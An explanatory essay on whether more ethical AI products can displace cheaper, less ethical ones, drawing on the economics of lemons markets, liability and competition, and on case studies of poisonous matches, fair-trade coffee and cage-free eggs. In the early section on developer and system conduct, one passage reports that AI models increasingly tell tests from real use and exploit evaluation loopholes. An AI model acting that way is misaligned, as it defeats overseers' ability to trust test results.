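# Can more ethical AI displace less ethical but more profitable AI in competitive markets?

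## When a safer product can beat a cheaper one

Companies that sell artificial intelligence compete on price, speed, ability and how much people enjoy the product. Some also compete on ethics, by offering a system that does less harm or deceives less than its rivals. This usually has drawbacks for the developer, who may spend money on testing, release months later, or accept a model that refuses requests a rival's model would carry out. The cost gap is the extra money, delay and lost performance that come with the more ethical product. AI researchers also call it the alignment tax, after "alignment", the work of making a system behave as people intend. If the more ethical product is released later, a faster rival may take the market first, a problem addressed by models of AI racing such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

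A safer product can cost more than its rival and still win if buyers will pay extra for it, courts make the rival's maker pay for the damage it causes, or a government bans the rival. Economists worked out most of what is known about these routes by studying older goods, such as used cars, and the reasoning applies to AI with few changes.

### The system's conduct and the developer's conduct

"More ethical AI" can refer to the behavior of a system or of the company that develops it. A system is more ethical than its rivals if, for example, it makes fewer false statements or brakes more reliably for pedestrians. A company is more ethical if it pays its data workers decently, tests its models before release, and turns away customers who want to use them to do serious harm.

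A developer can behave well while its AI system behaves badly, and the reverse. A company could train an honest chatbot on pirated books, or treat everyone in its supply chain well and sell a chatbot that flatters people into poor decisions. On developer conduct, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated documents on how they plan to manage risk as their models grow more capable. On system conduct, it notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company can therefore publish a careful plan in good faith and still ship a model that behaves worse in use than it did in testing.

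The difference matters commercially because buyers deal with the system and seldom with the developer. People who get bad advice from a chatbot may eventually find out, but they can wear out a pair of shoes without learning whether a child stitched them, and the shoes are no worse if one did. Buyers similarly tend to have only claims to go on when judging a developer's conduct, and those who pay extra for good conduct mostly get a clear conscience in return.

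### Harm to the buyer and harm to other people

Some safety features, such as seat belts, protect the person who bought the car, but others, such as software that detects cyclists, protect people who had no part in the sale. Harm to people who neither bought nor sold the product is external harm, which economists class as an externality. Dafoe (2022), in an overview of AI governance, defines externalities as the by-product effects of one party's actions on others, good or bad. The overview gives self-driving vehicles as an example, where the main externality is the driving software's effect on other road users. The owner of a car that drives aggressively gets home sooner, while cyclists bear part of the risk.

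Allan Dafoe, who founded the research centre GovAI and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that firms already have a reason to supply any safety that helps them win. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files will lose those users, so its maker will fix it without being told to. The safety to worry about is the kind that doesn't also improve performance. When competition tightens, firms put more into winning and less into that kind of safety.

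Carmakers and makers of baby goods advertise safety, and parents pay for it, so competition can make products safer. Dafoe accepts this, but he adds that a close contest can lead firms to take more risk even with themselves, much as bidders waste money in an auction where the losers also have to pay. Competition can therefore be dangerous even when an AI threatens only its developer and its customers, and more so when it also threatens others.

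Buyers do not always want protection, even for themselves. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 extra in the 1950s, about 2 percent of its buyers took them.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where the harm falls on the buyers, which are businesses such as travel agencies that rent a language model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Each agency can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so in the model agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The company that supplies the language model may spend too little, because its safety work helps every agency but it bargains over fees with each one separately and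 recovers only part of the gain.

This argument for competition is narrower than it first appears. Stronger competition also reduces the agencies' profits, which in some settings lowers total safety spending. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that further safety training never makes the model less useful, so the only drawback of that training is its financial cost.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

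Buyers who want safety and would pay for it still have to be able to recognise it. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) showed how a market can fail when buyers can't recognise quality, even if every good product has a willing buyer. His example was used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

Suppose a buyer would pay $10,000 for a sound car and $4,000 for a lemon. The owner of a sound car will not sell it for less than $8,000, and the owner of a lemon will accept $3,000. If buyers could tell the cars apart, both kinds would sell.

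Buyers cannot tell sound cars from lemons, so both must sell at the same price. If half the cars on offer are sound, a car picked at random is worth $7,000 to a buyer, halfway between the two values, and no sensible buyer will offer more. Owners of sound cars won't accept that little, so they withdraw. Once buyers realize that only lemons remain, the price drops to $4,000 or below.

*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared, gives the general condition: good sellers leave when they value the good product more than buyers value the average product on offer. With the prices above, honest owners stay if more than two thirds of the cars are sound, because the average car is then worth more than $8,000 to buyers. Whether an honest seller stays in the market therefore depends partly on how many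 other sellers are dishonest, which the honest seller does not control.

With many grades of quality, the result can be worse. Akerlof supposes that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Buyers value every car more than its owner does, so every car should be sold. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at only three quarters of p, so no price attracts buyers. The best cars leave the market first, then the next best, until nobody trades.

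Akerlof applied the argument to honesty in business, writing that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". The cost of cheating therefore includes both what the cheated buyers lose and the legitimate trade that never takes place.

Sellers and governments have found ways around the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by avoiding everything else sold under it. Licences let an outside body vouch for doctors and barbers. The Academy's paper adds, from Michael Spence's work, that a signal of quality works only if it costs a good seller sufficiently less than it costs a bad one. A guarantee meets this condition because a seller of lemons will have to honour it far more often. A press release about responsible AI shouldn't persuade anyone, because it costs both sellers the same.

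In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how buyers behave in a market where some AI systems are bad. They had 330 people judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round, a participant could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

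People who saw no information picked lemons about as often as if they had chosen at random, and they learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. Other groups saw an accuracy label, which a third of the lemons also carried. They used AI about as often as the first group but chose better systems. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, and the groups with labels earned 36 more coins per ten-round task when three systems were lemons and 24 more when six were. With nine lemons the gain fell to 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. A last group faced nine lemons with full information, so they could see which system was good, but they delegated only 58 percent of their decisions to AI.

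The experimenters held prices fixed and simulated the systems, so no honest seller could leave. Quality meant accuracy, and the experiment did not include harm to outsiders. Within those limits, the evidence that disclosure helps the better product compete is mixed. A partial label helped most where lemons were scarce. Real AI systems may be harder to label than simulated ones, because if models behave differently under test, as Bengio and colleagues report, even an expert inspector has trouble vouching for them.

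### What competition does to a seller's scruples

The sellers discussed so far have cared only about money. Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) assumes that a firm's owner wants to behave ethically and, as with other things people value, will pay more for it when rich than when poor. If a competitor finds a cheaper but less ethical way to produce and cuts its prices, the owner's income falls. The owner then spends less on ethical behavior, as on everything else, even without being greedy.

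Child labour is the clearest of Shleifer's five cases. If one firm hires children and lowers its prices, its competitors must do the same, close, or at least find it harder to afford not to. Bribery spreads in the same way when a bribe lets a company avoid customs duty, because the company's lower costs force its competitors to bribe too. But if the company has to pay the bribe on top of the duty, its costs rise and it has a reason to complain to the police. The other cases are inflated executive pay, manipulated earnings reports and the commercial ventures of universities. All five concern the producer's conduct rather than defects that customers would notice in the goods.

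Shleifer is sceptical of the usual remedies. Customers are too slow to punish unethical firms, because most shoppers today want a low price and think little about who made the product. Moral pressure works on a well-known firm with profits to spare, such as Nike, but rarely on a subcontractor with none. Regulation works better in principle, but a government with weak enforcement will probably fail to stop unethical cost-cutting.

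Even so, Shleifer expects competition to be good for ethics in the long run because it drives innovation and growth, which make societies richer. He argues that richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour, both as consumers and through the state. Their moral views also shift from tribal loyalties towards wider rules of cooperation, which tend to suit a working economy better. He argues from examples in a short essay and doesn't estimate how long this improvement takes. Growth changes incomes and moral views over decades, while an AI company can release several models in a year.

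Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the first half of the argument. They agree that a firm loses more customers by behaving ethically when competition is stronger. But stronger competition also lowers the profit on each customer, so a firm gains less from each one it wins by cutting corners. Under fairly weak assumptions, the two effects cancel exactly.

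The algebra is short. Let a supplier choose how ethical to be, a. Each unit then costs m(a) to make, gives the supplier moral satisfaction worth W(a) in money, and loses φ(a) of its appeal to buyers. Buyers look at the net price P, meaning the sticker price plus φ(a). The supplier's total satisfaction, profit and conscience together, is

[P − φ(a) − m(a) + W(a)] × quantity sold.

The quantity depends on P and on what rivals charge. Once P is fixed, a appears only inside the bracket, so the best choice of a is the one that maximizes W(a) − φ(a) − m(a). More competition changes P and the quantity, but not the best choice of a.

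The two papers differ in how they model ethical concern. In Shleifer's, owners give up income to act ethically, and poorer owners give up less. In Dewatripont and Tirole's, the supplier cares about the ethics of each unit it sells, and being poorer does not in itself change its conduct. Their result also requires flexible prices. Where a regulator or platform fixes the price, firms can compete only on the product itself, and if customers prefer the less ethical version, more competition makes conduct worse. A free chatbot seems to be such a case, since its maker cannot cut the price further. The other exception is a very ethical supplier that would lose money by acting as it prefers. That firm has to lower its standards to match its rivals' or find protection from their competition, which is close to what Shleifer said about firms with no profits to spare.

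### The condition for winning a buyer

A single inequality can hold most of this. Take one buyer choosing between a safer product and a cheaper one, and define five quantities:

- c is the cost gap per unit.
- b is what the buyer would pay extra for the safer product if its safety were certain.
- k is credibility, how far the buyer believes the claim to be safer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).
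- h is the external harm that the cheaper product does per unit, in money.
- λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the share of that harm its seller must pay for, mainly through liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused.

The safer product wins the buyer when

**k·b + λ·h > c**

The formula assumes that competition holds each price down to the seller's costs, and that the safer product does no external harm. If the cheaper product costs 20 to make, its price is 20 + λ·h, because the seller has to cover the damages. The safer product's price is 20 + c. It therefore costs the buyer c − λ·h more, and the buyer pays the difference only if the safety claim, discounted for doubt, is worth more than that.

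Suppose c = 4, b = 3, k = 0.5, h = 10 and λ = 0.1. The cheaper product sells for 21 and the safer one for 24. The buyer would pay 3 more for certain safety but only half believes the claim, so the safer product is worth only 1.5 more to them, which is less than the price difference of 3. The left side of the inequality is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is less than the cost gap of 4. The safer product therefore loses, even though spending the extra 4 would have spared other people 10 in harm.

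| Change from the starting case | k·b | λ·h | Left side | Against c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0.5, λ = 0.1) | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Loses |
| Buyer fully believes the claim (k = 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | Tie |
| Seller pays for more of the harm (λ = 0.3) | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | Wins |
| Buyer believes nothing, seller pays half (k = 0, λ = 0.5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | Wins |

A better label or reputation can bring the safer product to a tie at most, even with perfect credibility (k = 1), because this buyer does not care enough about safety for that alone to cover the gap. Liability can do more because it raises the rival's price, which affects even a buyer who has never heard of the safety claim. But somebody has to trace the harm to the product and collect damages, which may be difficult for a harm such as a slightly less honest public debate.

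A ban removes the cheaper rival, so the inequality no longer applies. A minimum standard, meaning a legal floor on quality or safety, does the same if the cheaper product falls below it. Some buyers will then go without rather than buy the safer product at 24.

The assumptions don't hold in every case. A firm with a strong brand may earn enough to absorb part of c, which is why moral pressure could work on Nike. A rival with patient investors may sell below cost, and then the safer firm has to cover that discount as well. If the safer product also causes external harm, and both sellers pay for the same share of the harm their products cause, h should be the difference between the two harms.

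The quantity b can also be negative. Dewatripont and Tirole give three reasons why a buyer might favour the less ethical seller: the harm falls on someone else, the buyer does not understand the product, or the buyer gives in to a present temptation, as with overprescribed opioids. The first is external harm, and the second is largely a matter of credibility. Temptation is more difficult to address because credibility can work against the ethical seller. If people enjoy a chatbot's flattery, they would pay to avoid a truthful one, and convincing them that a rival really is truthful makes it harder to sell.

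Shleifer's hope for growth fits the same terms. Richer buyers have a higher b, and richer states enforce their laws better, which raises λ.

### Displacement, imitation and niche

The inequality applies to one buyer. A market has many buyers, with different values of b and different degrees of trust, and several outcomes are possible.

Displacement means the less ethical product loses most of its sales or leaves the market. This is likely if the inequality holds for most buyers and the rival cannot or will not change.

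Rivals can often imitate the more ethical firm by adopting its practice, and so stay in the market. The firm that went first may then gain no customers, and may even regret the expense, but the people who would have been harmed are as well off as if the rivals had been displaced. A ban can lead to either imitation or displacement, depending on whether the makers of the banned product can afford to switch.

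If the inequality holds for only a minority of buyers, the more ethical product keeps those buyers as a niche and the cheaper one keeps the rest. In the starting case, a buyer has to value certain safety at more than 6 to choose the safer product. If one buyer in ten does, the safer firm may run a healthy business on a tenth of the market, but nine tenths of the external harm continues. Raising λ to 0.3 lowers the threshold to 2, which expands the niche to include buyers who value certain safety at between 2 and 6.

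A seller that copies a competitor's safety claim but not its safety practices adds a lemon to the market. Buyers who discover this will lower k for every firm that makes the claim, including those that do follow the practices.

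## White phosphorus matches: a safer product that needed a ban

From the 1850s, manufacturers knew how to make matches without poisoning their workers, but many kept making a poisonous kind, tipped with white phosphorus, for another fifty years or more. The poisonous match was cheaper and lit on any rough surface, while the safety match lit only on a strip on its own box. The poisonous match mostly injured factory workers, not the households that bought it.

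### What white phosphorus did to match workers

Workers breathed phosphorus fumes while they mixed the paste, dipped the sticks and packed the boxes, and particles on their hands reached their mouths. The economist John B. Andrews investigated the American industry for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1910). He wrote that, according to the accepted theory of the time, the poison entered through decayed teeth and killed the jawbone, which slowly broke down into pus. Surgeons sometimes had to take out the whole jaw. Workers called the disease, phosphorus necrosis, "phossy jaw". A dentist told the investigators about an old woman who had lived without a lower jaw for twenty years and chewed by pressing food against her upper jaw with her thumb.

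Official counts of the disease were low, but firms hid cases. *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023) cites a report to Parliament of 36 cases between 1894 and 1897 among 3,134 British workers who handled phosphorus. Bryant & May, the largest match company in London, failed to report 17 cases, and its fines and costs came to £25 9s, or about thirty shillings a case. American manufacturers said the disease had not been serious for twenty years, but Andrews soon found records of more than 100 cases, 82 of them by visiting the homes of people from three factories.

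Phossy jaw was an external harm of the match trade. In principle, workers could have demanded higher wages to cover the risk, but few knew enough about it. Andrews found factories with no warning notices, and one manager said his firm had used phosphorus for five years before an outbreak of necrosis revealed the danger.

Buyers did run some risk, since the matches could catch fire by accident and a small child who sucked the heads could die. A safer match was therefore worth something to a household, though much less than to the workers who made matches.

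Safety matches used red phosphorus, which is harmless when pure. Manufacturers make it by heating white phosphorus in a closed vessel. Johan Lundström, a Swede, put red phosphorus on the side of the box, patented the design in 1855 and sold the British rights to Bryant & May for £100. A medical note, *Phosphor-Necrosis* (1865), already described red phosphorus as workable in matches and supported a proposal to ban the white kind. But the extra heating step made red phosphorus more expensive than white, and safety matches were less convenient because they needed the box to light.

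### The Salvation Army's match factory

The Salvation Army, a Protestant church and charity, tried to sell safety matches on ethical grounds. It opened a factory in Old Ford, in the East End of London, in 1891, three years after a strike at Bryant & May had made match workers a popular cause. About seventy people began work there, according to Oxley-Brennan's *The Salvation Army match factory*. They worked from eight to six, six days a week, with an hour for lunch and two tea breaks.

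Sources disagree about how much better the Salvation Army paid. *‘Buy Cheap, Buy Dear!’* (Janssen, 2022) quotes the Army's own newspaper, which said the Army paid 25 to 50 percent more than other firms for both matches and boxes. Montagu Williams, a London magistrate whose 1894 account The Victorian Web reprints, called the Army's scale only "slightly higher". He reported that ordinary workers elsewhere earned seven to ten shillings a week, up from four to eight before the strike. A rival firm's manager told him the firm could pay the Army's rates too if it had the same demand for safety matches. Families who made matchboxes at home earned 2¼ to 2¾ pence per 144 boxes and had to supply their own paste and twine.

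The Army's matches cost twice as much as the cheap ones. In 1893 its newspaper gave the price of a dozen boxes as 2½ pence for the Army's matches and 1¼ pence for what it called "blood matches". For a match worker earning seven shillings (84 pence) a week, the difference was about 1.5 percent of weekly pay.

The Army campaigned hard to persuade buyers. Each box of "Lights in Darkest England" listed reasons to buy the matches, starting with raising the wages of matchbox makers. The newspaper printed stories and poems about phossy jaw, listed the shops that stocked the matches, and advertised for 100,000 shopkeepers to sell them. Supporters could join a British Match Consumers' League, whose members pledged to buy only British matches made by workers who were neither underpaid nor at risk of disease. They also promised to "worry" their grocer at least twice a week until he stocked the Army's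 brand.

Sales fell anyway. According to the Salvation Army International Heritage Centre's *'Matches and Morals'* (2019), even Salvationists were said to be buying the cheaper brands, and the best customers were other churches, co-operatives and trade unions. Janssen suggests that the Army overestimated what its poorer members could pay for a daily necessity and never reached enough of the richer people who could afford it. The Army brought out a cheaper match, the Briton, which sold for 2 pence a dozen in 1897. By then the factory had closed once, in December 1894. In 1899 it employed 65 people in a building with room for 300, and in 1901 another company took it over.

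The Army called the closure a victory, saying that commercial firms had adopted its practices. The claim has some merit. Oxley-Brennan writes that Bryant & May adopted a safer composition in 1900, and considers the factory a success because it made the trade and the public aware of the problem. The historian Louise Raw, cited by Janssen, describes the Army's founder, William Booth, showing members of Parliament and journalists around the factory. Janssen is more doubtful. She finds no direct evidence that the factory advanced legislation, and she interprets its increasingly forceful advertising as a sign that the Army had meant it to succeed as a business. Bryant & May also had other reasons to change by 1900, since newspapers had exposed its unreported cases two years earlier.

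### A harmless match that struck anywhere

The London factory asked buyers to pay double for a less convenient match. An American company later ran what amounts to a fairer test when, a few years before Andrews's investigation, it put thousands of boxes of a nonpoisonous match on the market. These matches lit on wood, cloth and other ordinary surfaces, and the company's president said they cost less than 5 percent more to make. The company advertised on the box that they contained no phosphorus and were "a new discovery", but it gave them up.

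Andrews blamed public ignorance, since people who had never heard of phossy jaw had no reason to pay even slightly more to prevent it. In London, the Salvation Army had told buyers about the disease at length, but its matches cost twice as much. Neither seller offered informed buyers a convenient match that was nearly as cheap, so their failures don't show that such a match would have failed.

Phosphorus sesquisulphide, a compound of phosphorus and sulphur, made the new match possible. It came from France, where the state had a monopoly on matches and so had to compensate the workers it poisoned. When officials noticed that these payments were using up the profits, they had experts look for a replacement for white phosphorus. France stopped using white phosphorus in 1897. In the inequality, λ was far higher for the French state, which paid for the harm, than for Bryant & May.

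### From regulation to prohibition

Most governments tried to make match factories safer before they banned white phosphorus. They ordered better ventilation, dental inspections, mouthwash and separate lunch rooms. Cases of phosphorus poisoning became rarer but did not stop. Finland gave up on regulation and banned white phosphorus from its match factories in 1872, and Denmark followed in 1874. Andrews reported that neither country had had a case since.

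Countries that exported matches hesitated to ban white phosphorus. Devlin writes that Britain did not act in the 1890s mainly because it feared losing its export trade to competitors under no such restriction. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they would welcome a ban as soon as other countries adopted one. To solve this problem, seven countries (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland) agreed in a treaty at Berne in 1906 to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. The import ban stopped foreign firms from undercutting those that had switched. Britain passed its own law in December 1908 and joined the treaty. The law banned manufacture and import from the start of 1910 and retail sale a year later.

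The United States had the same problem among its own states. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss, 1994) explains that no state wanted to act first and drive its match factories elsewhere. The federal government had no power to regulate business within a state, but it could tax. A tax had already worked in Russia, which had taxed white phosphorus matches since 1892 and doubled the rate in 1905. By 1906, only one Russian match in fifty contained white phosphorus. The American Association for Labor Legislation, a group of reforming economists whose secretary was Andrews, drafted a similar bill, and Representative John Esch introduced it in 1910.

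One obstacle to a ban was the patent on sesquisulphide. The Diamond Match Company, the leading American producer, owned the US rights, so a law against white phosphorus could have left its competitors dependent on it. Diamond offered to license them on equal terms if the law passed. The smaller firms signed, but their representative told Congress they had done so "through fear of impending legislation". Diamond then handed the patent to trustees, who asked President Taft to call on the company to give it up. Diamond agreed, and in January 1911 the Commissioner of Patents cancelled the patent. According to a letter Moss cites from one of the association's leaders, Diamond had begun to cooperate only after the reformers documented necrosis among its own workers, which it had previously denied.

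Congress passed the tax in April 1912. The act, reprinted in United States Internal Revenue's *Regulations Concerning White Phosphorus Matches under Internal-Revenue Law* (1913), set the rate at two cents per hundred matches from July 1913. It also banned imports from January 1913 and exports from January 1914.

Nobody expected the tax to raise money. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches sold for about five cents, and the tax added ten to twenty. Making matches without white phosphorus cost less than 5 percent more, or less than a quarter of a cent per box, so the tax was at least forty times the cost gap. It had the effect of a very large λ·h, although the money would have gone to the Treasury and not to the injured workers.

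### How much the substitute did and how much the law did

Where the law still allowed white phosphorus matches, a harmless alternative did not displace them. Sweden is the best example, because it was the home of the safety match and its manufacturers knew how to make it. It banned the sale of phosphorus matches at home but let its factories make them for export until 1920. According to a Swedish study cited in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926), about 600 Swedish workers still made them between 1911 and 1915, and six developed necrosis. In America, two large manufacturers besides Diamond told Andrews that they would gladly obey a uniform law, but neither had switched alone.

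Britain is the best evidence against the need for a ban. Bryant & May, the country's best-known match firm, may have changed its match composition in 1900, eight years before Parliament acted. Ward's figures also show 37 reported cases of necrosis in Britain and Ireland between 1893 and 1898, but an average of only one a year from 1906 to 1908, before the ban took effect. Stricter factory rules probably account for part of the fall, and firms had a record of hiding cases. Even so, the use of white phosphorus in Britain seems to have been declining before the ban ended it.

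Finland and Denmark banned white phosphorus matches without sesquisulphide as a substitute. They acted more than twenty years before France adopted it, when the only alternative was a match that had to be struck on its box. But Denmark had only seven match factories in 1874, with 256 workers, 180 of them children, so the ban threatened few livelihoods. Britain, which had 25 factories and more than 4,000 workers in 1896, waited to ban white phosphorus matches until a harmless match could do everything the old one did.

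Historians weigh the causes differently. The medical review *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the American tax and the reformers who lobbied for it, but also partly credits the availability of sesquisulphide. Devlin points out that safety matches were sold in Britain for years while the government declined to act, which suggests that a substitute was not enough to produce a law.

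Scholars also disagree about who drove American reform. Gabriel Kolko and James Weinstein portrayed business leaders as the dominant force behind the laws of this period. If they were right, the match tax could hardly have passed without a substitute that manufacturers would accept. Moss argues that business support was important, but that the companies depended on academic and middle-class reformers to start the campaign and carry it through. On his account, by 1909 nearly everyone involved wanted the poisonous match gone, and the main obstacle was the federal system. The substitute had helped produce that agreement, because a ban would no longer deprive households of a popular kind of match. Without the substitute, an American law would probably have come later and met more resistance.

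Fireworks suggest what might have happened to match making without a substitute or a federal law. In 1925, three of the 57 American fireworks makers still used white phosphorus, in a noisy toy that looked like a sweet. At least nine children died after eating one around the Fourth of July that year. The three makers were looking for a replacement and said they regretted using the poison, but they told Ward that if one factory stopped making the toy, another would supply it. One maker asked for a federal ban, and in January 1926 their trade association voted to support the government's efforts to remove white phosphorus from the industry.

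The Salvation Army's match failed because buyers would not pay double for it (k·b was smaller than c). The harmless strike-anywhere match displaced the poisonous one through imitation. Bans and a prohibitive tax drove the poisonous match off the market, and its makers could afford to switch because the substitute had made c small.

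## Fair-trade coffee and cage-free eggs: what buyers pay for ethics

The Salvation Army asked match buyers to pay double, which few shoppers would do for anyone else's welfare. Economists have since measured how people respond to smaller premiums, and some of the best evidence comes from fair-trade coffee and cage-free eggs. Both labels make ethical claims about the producer's conduct, which shoppers cannot judge from the coffee or eggs.

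### Fair-trade coffee in 26 grocery stores

Fair Trade is a certification scheme run by non-profit organisations. It guarantees coffee farmers a minimum price plus a premium, which in the early 2010s were $1.35 and 20 cents a pound. It also forbids forced and child labour. Its inspectors check the farms, so shoppers don't have to rely on the coffee company's word, which should raise credibility (k in the inequality).

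In a 2006 survey, more than 75 percent of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair-trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar extra. But a few years later, fair-trade coffee had just over 3 percent of the American retail market. People answering a survey may want to look generous, and they don't have to spend any money to do so.

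In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested shoppers' behaviour in 26 New England stores of a large grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. The stores sold coffee beans from self-service bins. Two of the best sellers, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, already had Fair Trade certification, but few shoppers would have noticed. For four weeks, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on both bins, while the other half used a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name. Then the two groups of stores swapped labels.

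The Fair Trade label raised combined sales of the two coffees by about 10 percent. Sales of the blend rose by 13 percent and sales of the French roast by 8 percent, though the French roast's gain is less certain. The two coffees made up about 18 percent of the stores' bulk coffee sales, so the gain equalled less than 2 percent of all the stores' bulk coffee sales, even though the labelled coffee cost no more than before.

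In a second experiment, the stores kept Fair Trade labels on both coffees but took turns raising their prices by a dollar, with a message linking the higher price to Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast held steady, but sales of the cheaper blend fell by about 30 percent. Some of the blend's buyers seem to have switched to a Colombian coffee, the only other one that cost $10.99.

The French roast's result was unusual. In the chain's past sales promotions, which did not mention Fair Trade, a 1 percent change in a coffee's price typically moved its sales by about 4 percent in the opposite direction. At that rate, an 8 percent price rise would have cut the French roast's sales by about a third. But the estimate for the French roast is imprecise, and a fall of around 12 percent would also fit the data. The blend's buyers were nearly as sensitive to price as they had been without the label.

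Many French roast buyers therefore seem to have valued the label at a dollar or more, while many of the blend's buyers did not. Incomes in the stores' neighbourhoods did not clearly explain the difference. The chain may also have attracted customers unusually sympathetic to fair trade. In a short survey at the stores, 90 percent of shoppers knew what the Fair Trade label meant, while national surveys had found only 23 to 39 percent of consumers recognised it. But the experiments took place during a deep recession, when shoppers had more reason than usual to save a dollar.

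A dollar was also five times the 20-cent premium that farmers received. The chain normally charged no more for certified coffee than for similar uncertified coffee, and Hainmueller and colleagues report that most large American coffee retailers did the same, presumably because they could absorb the cost. Even with such a small cost gap, uncertified coffee kept nearly all of the market. Coffee companies had little reason to join the scheme because they lost few customers by staying out. During the label experiment, the uncertified coffee that lost the most sales, a darker French roast, lost about 9 percent.

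### Harm to a third party in laboratory markets

Shoppers may buy the cheaper product because they don't know how much harm it does. In a laboratory, experimenters can tell them. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a market with sellers, buyers and a third group who could only lose money. Sellers could make a cheap product that took money from someone in the third group, or pay more to make one that didn't.

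In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the harmless product, and it sold at a higher price. This generally held even when the experimenters added competing sellers or gave buyers less information. In China, the harmful product was significantly more common, although Chinese participants showed as much concern for others as Swiss ones in similar choices outside a market. The two groups may have had different ideas of what is acceptable in trade. In both countries, people showed less concern for the third party as buyers than in comparable choices outside a market.

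Bartling, Valero and Weber varied buyers' incomes in a laboratory market and found that higher incomes raised the share of responsible purchases. This is laboratory evidence for Shleifer's hope that richer societies will pay more for ethical behaviour.

Armin Falk and Nora Szech reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Morals and Markets* (2013). They offered 787 people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die. Laboratories would otherwise have killed these mice, which were left over from animal research, but the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved. When people decided alone between €10 and the life of a mouse, 45.9 percent took the money. When a buyer and a seller instead bargained over how to split €20, with the mouse dying if they agreed, 72.2 percent of sellers (26 out of 36) were willing to accept €10 or less.

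Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. A news report, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), applies their finding to people who object to child labour but still look for the cheapest electronics and clothes.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that the experiment shows the opposite. They point out that shoppers rarely haggle. Shoppers accept or refuse a fixed price, as did the people in the experiment who decided alone, and those people were less willing to let the mouse die. Breyer and Weimann also compared how many mice died, instead of the prices people stated, and found almost no difference between people who decided alone (45.9 percent) and pairs who bargained (47.7 percent). The objection about fixed prices is strong for groceries, because the coffee buyers also faced fixed prices.

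Falk and Szech had also compared a single private decision with ten rounds of bargaining. To separate the effect of bargaining from that of repetition, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, ran both the private decision and the bargaining for one round and for ten. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The percentages below are the shares of participants who were willing, at least once, to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

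| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Private decision | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made no significant difference, but repetition did. Over ten rounds of private decisions, about 60 percent of participants changed their price at least once. Their strictest choices were about as moral as those of people who decided only once, but nearly nine in ten accepted 10 francs or less in at least one round. Bartling and colleagues suggest people may treat one good choice as permission for a worse one later. If so, people who shop every week have many chances to make exceptions.

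*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of whether competition makes people behave less morally. 45 research teams each designed an experiment, and across 18,123 participants, competition made behavior slightly less moral, by about 0.09 standard deviations. The effect varied widely between designs, and in two of them competition seemed to improve behavior. Competition alone therefore probably explains little of why most shoppers buy the less ethical product.

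### What Californians bought and how they voted

Hens suffer in small wire cages, but they have no legal recourse, and egg buyers never see them. The cost gap is also much larger for cage-free eggs than for fair-trade coffee, because the hens need more space and labour. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite supermarket data in which cage-free white eggs cost a dollar a dozen more than conventional ones, a premium of 56 percent. They also report that specialty eggs of all kinds made up only 3.8 percent of the American shell-egg market in January 2010.

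Californians nevertheless voted twice against cages. In 2008 they passed Proposition 2, which banned small cages on the state's farms. In a survey question reprinted in *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk put the yes vote at 63 percent, when only 5 to 10 percent of the eggs Californians bought were cage-free. In 2018 they passed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens from January 2022. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) compares that vote with retail data.

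The gap between how people vote and what they buy extends beyond eggs. In 1976, Michigan voters approved mandatory deposits on drink containers, although most of them bought drinks in non-returnable containers.

| Ballot measure | Voted yes | Share of purchases that already complied |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, drinks containers, 1976 | 64% | Under 15% for beer, under 25% for soft drinks |
| California, Proposition 2, 2008 | 63% | 5 to 10% |
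| California, Proposition 12, 2018 | Over 60% | 14% |

### Why people vote for what they do not buy

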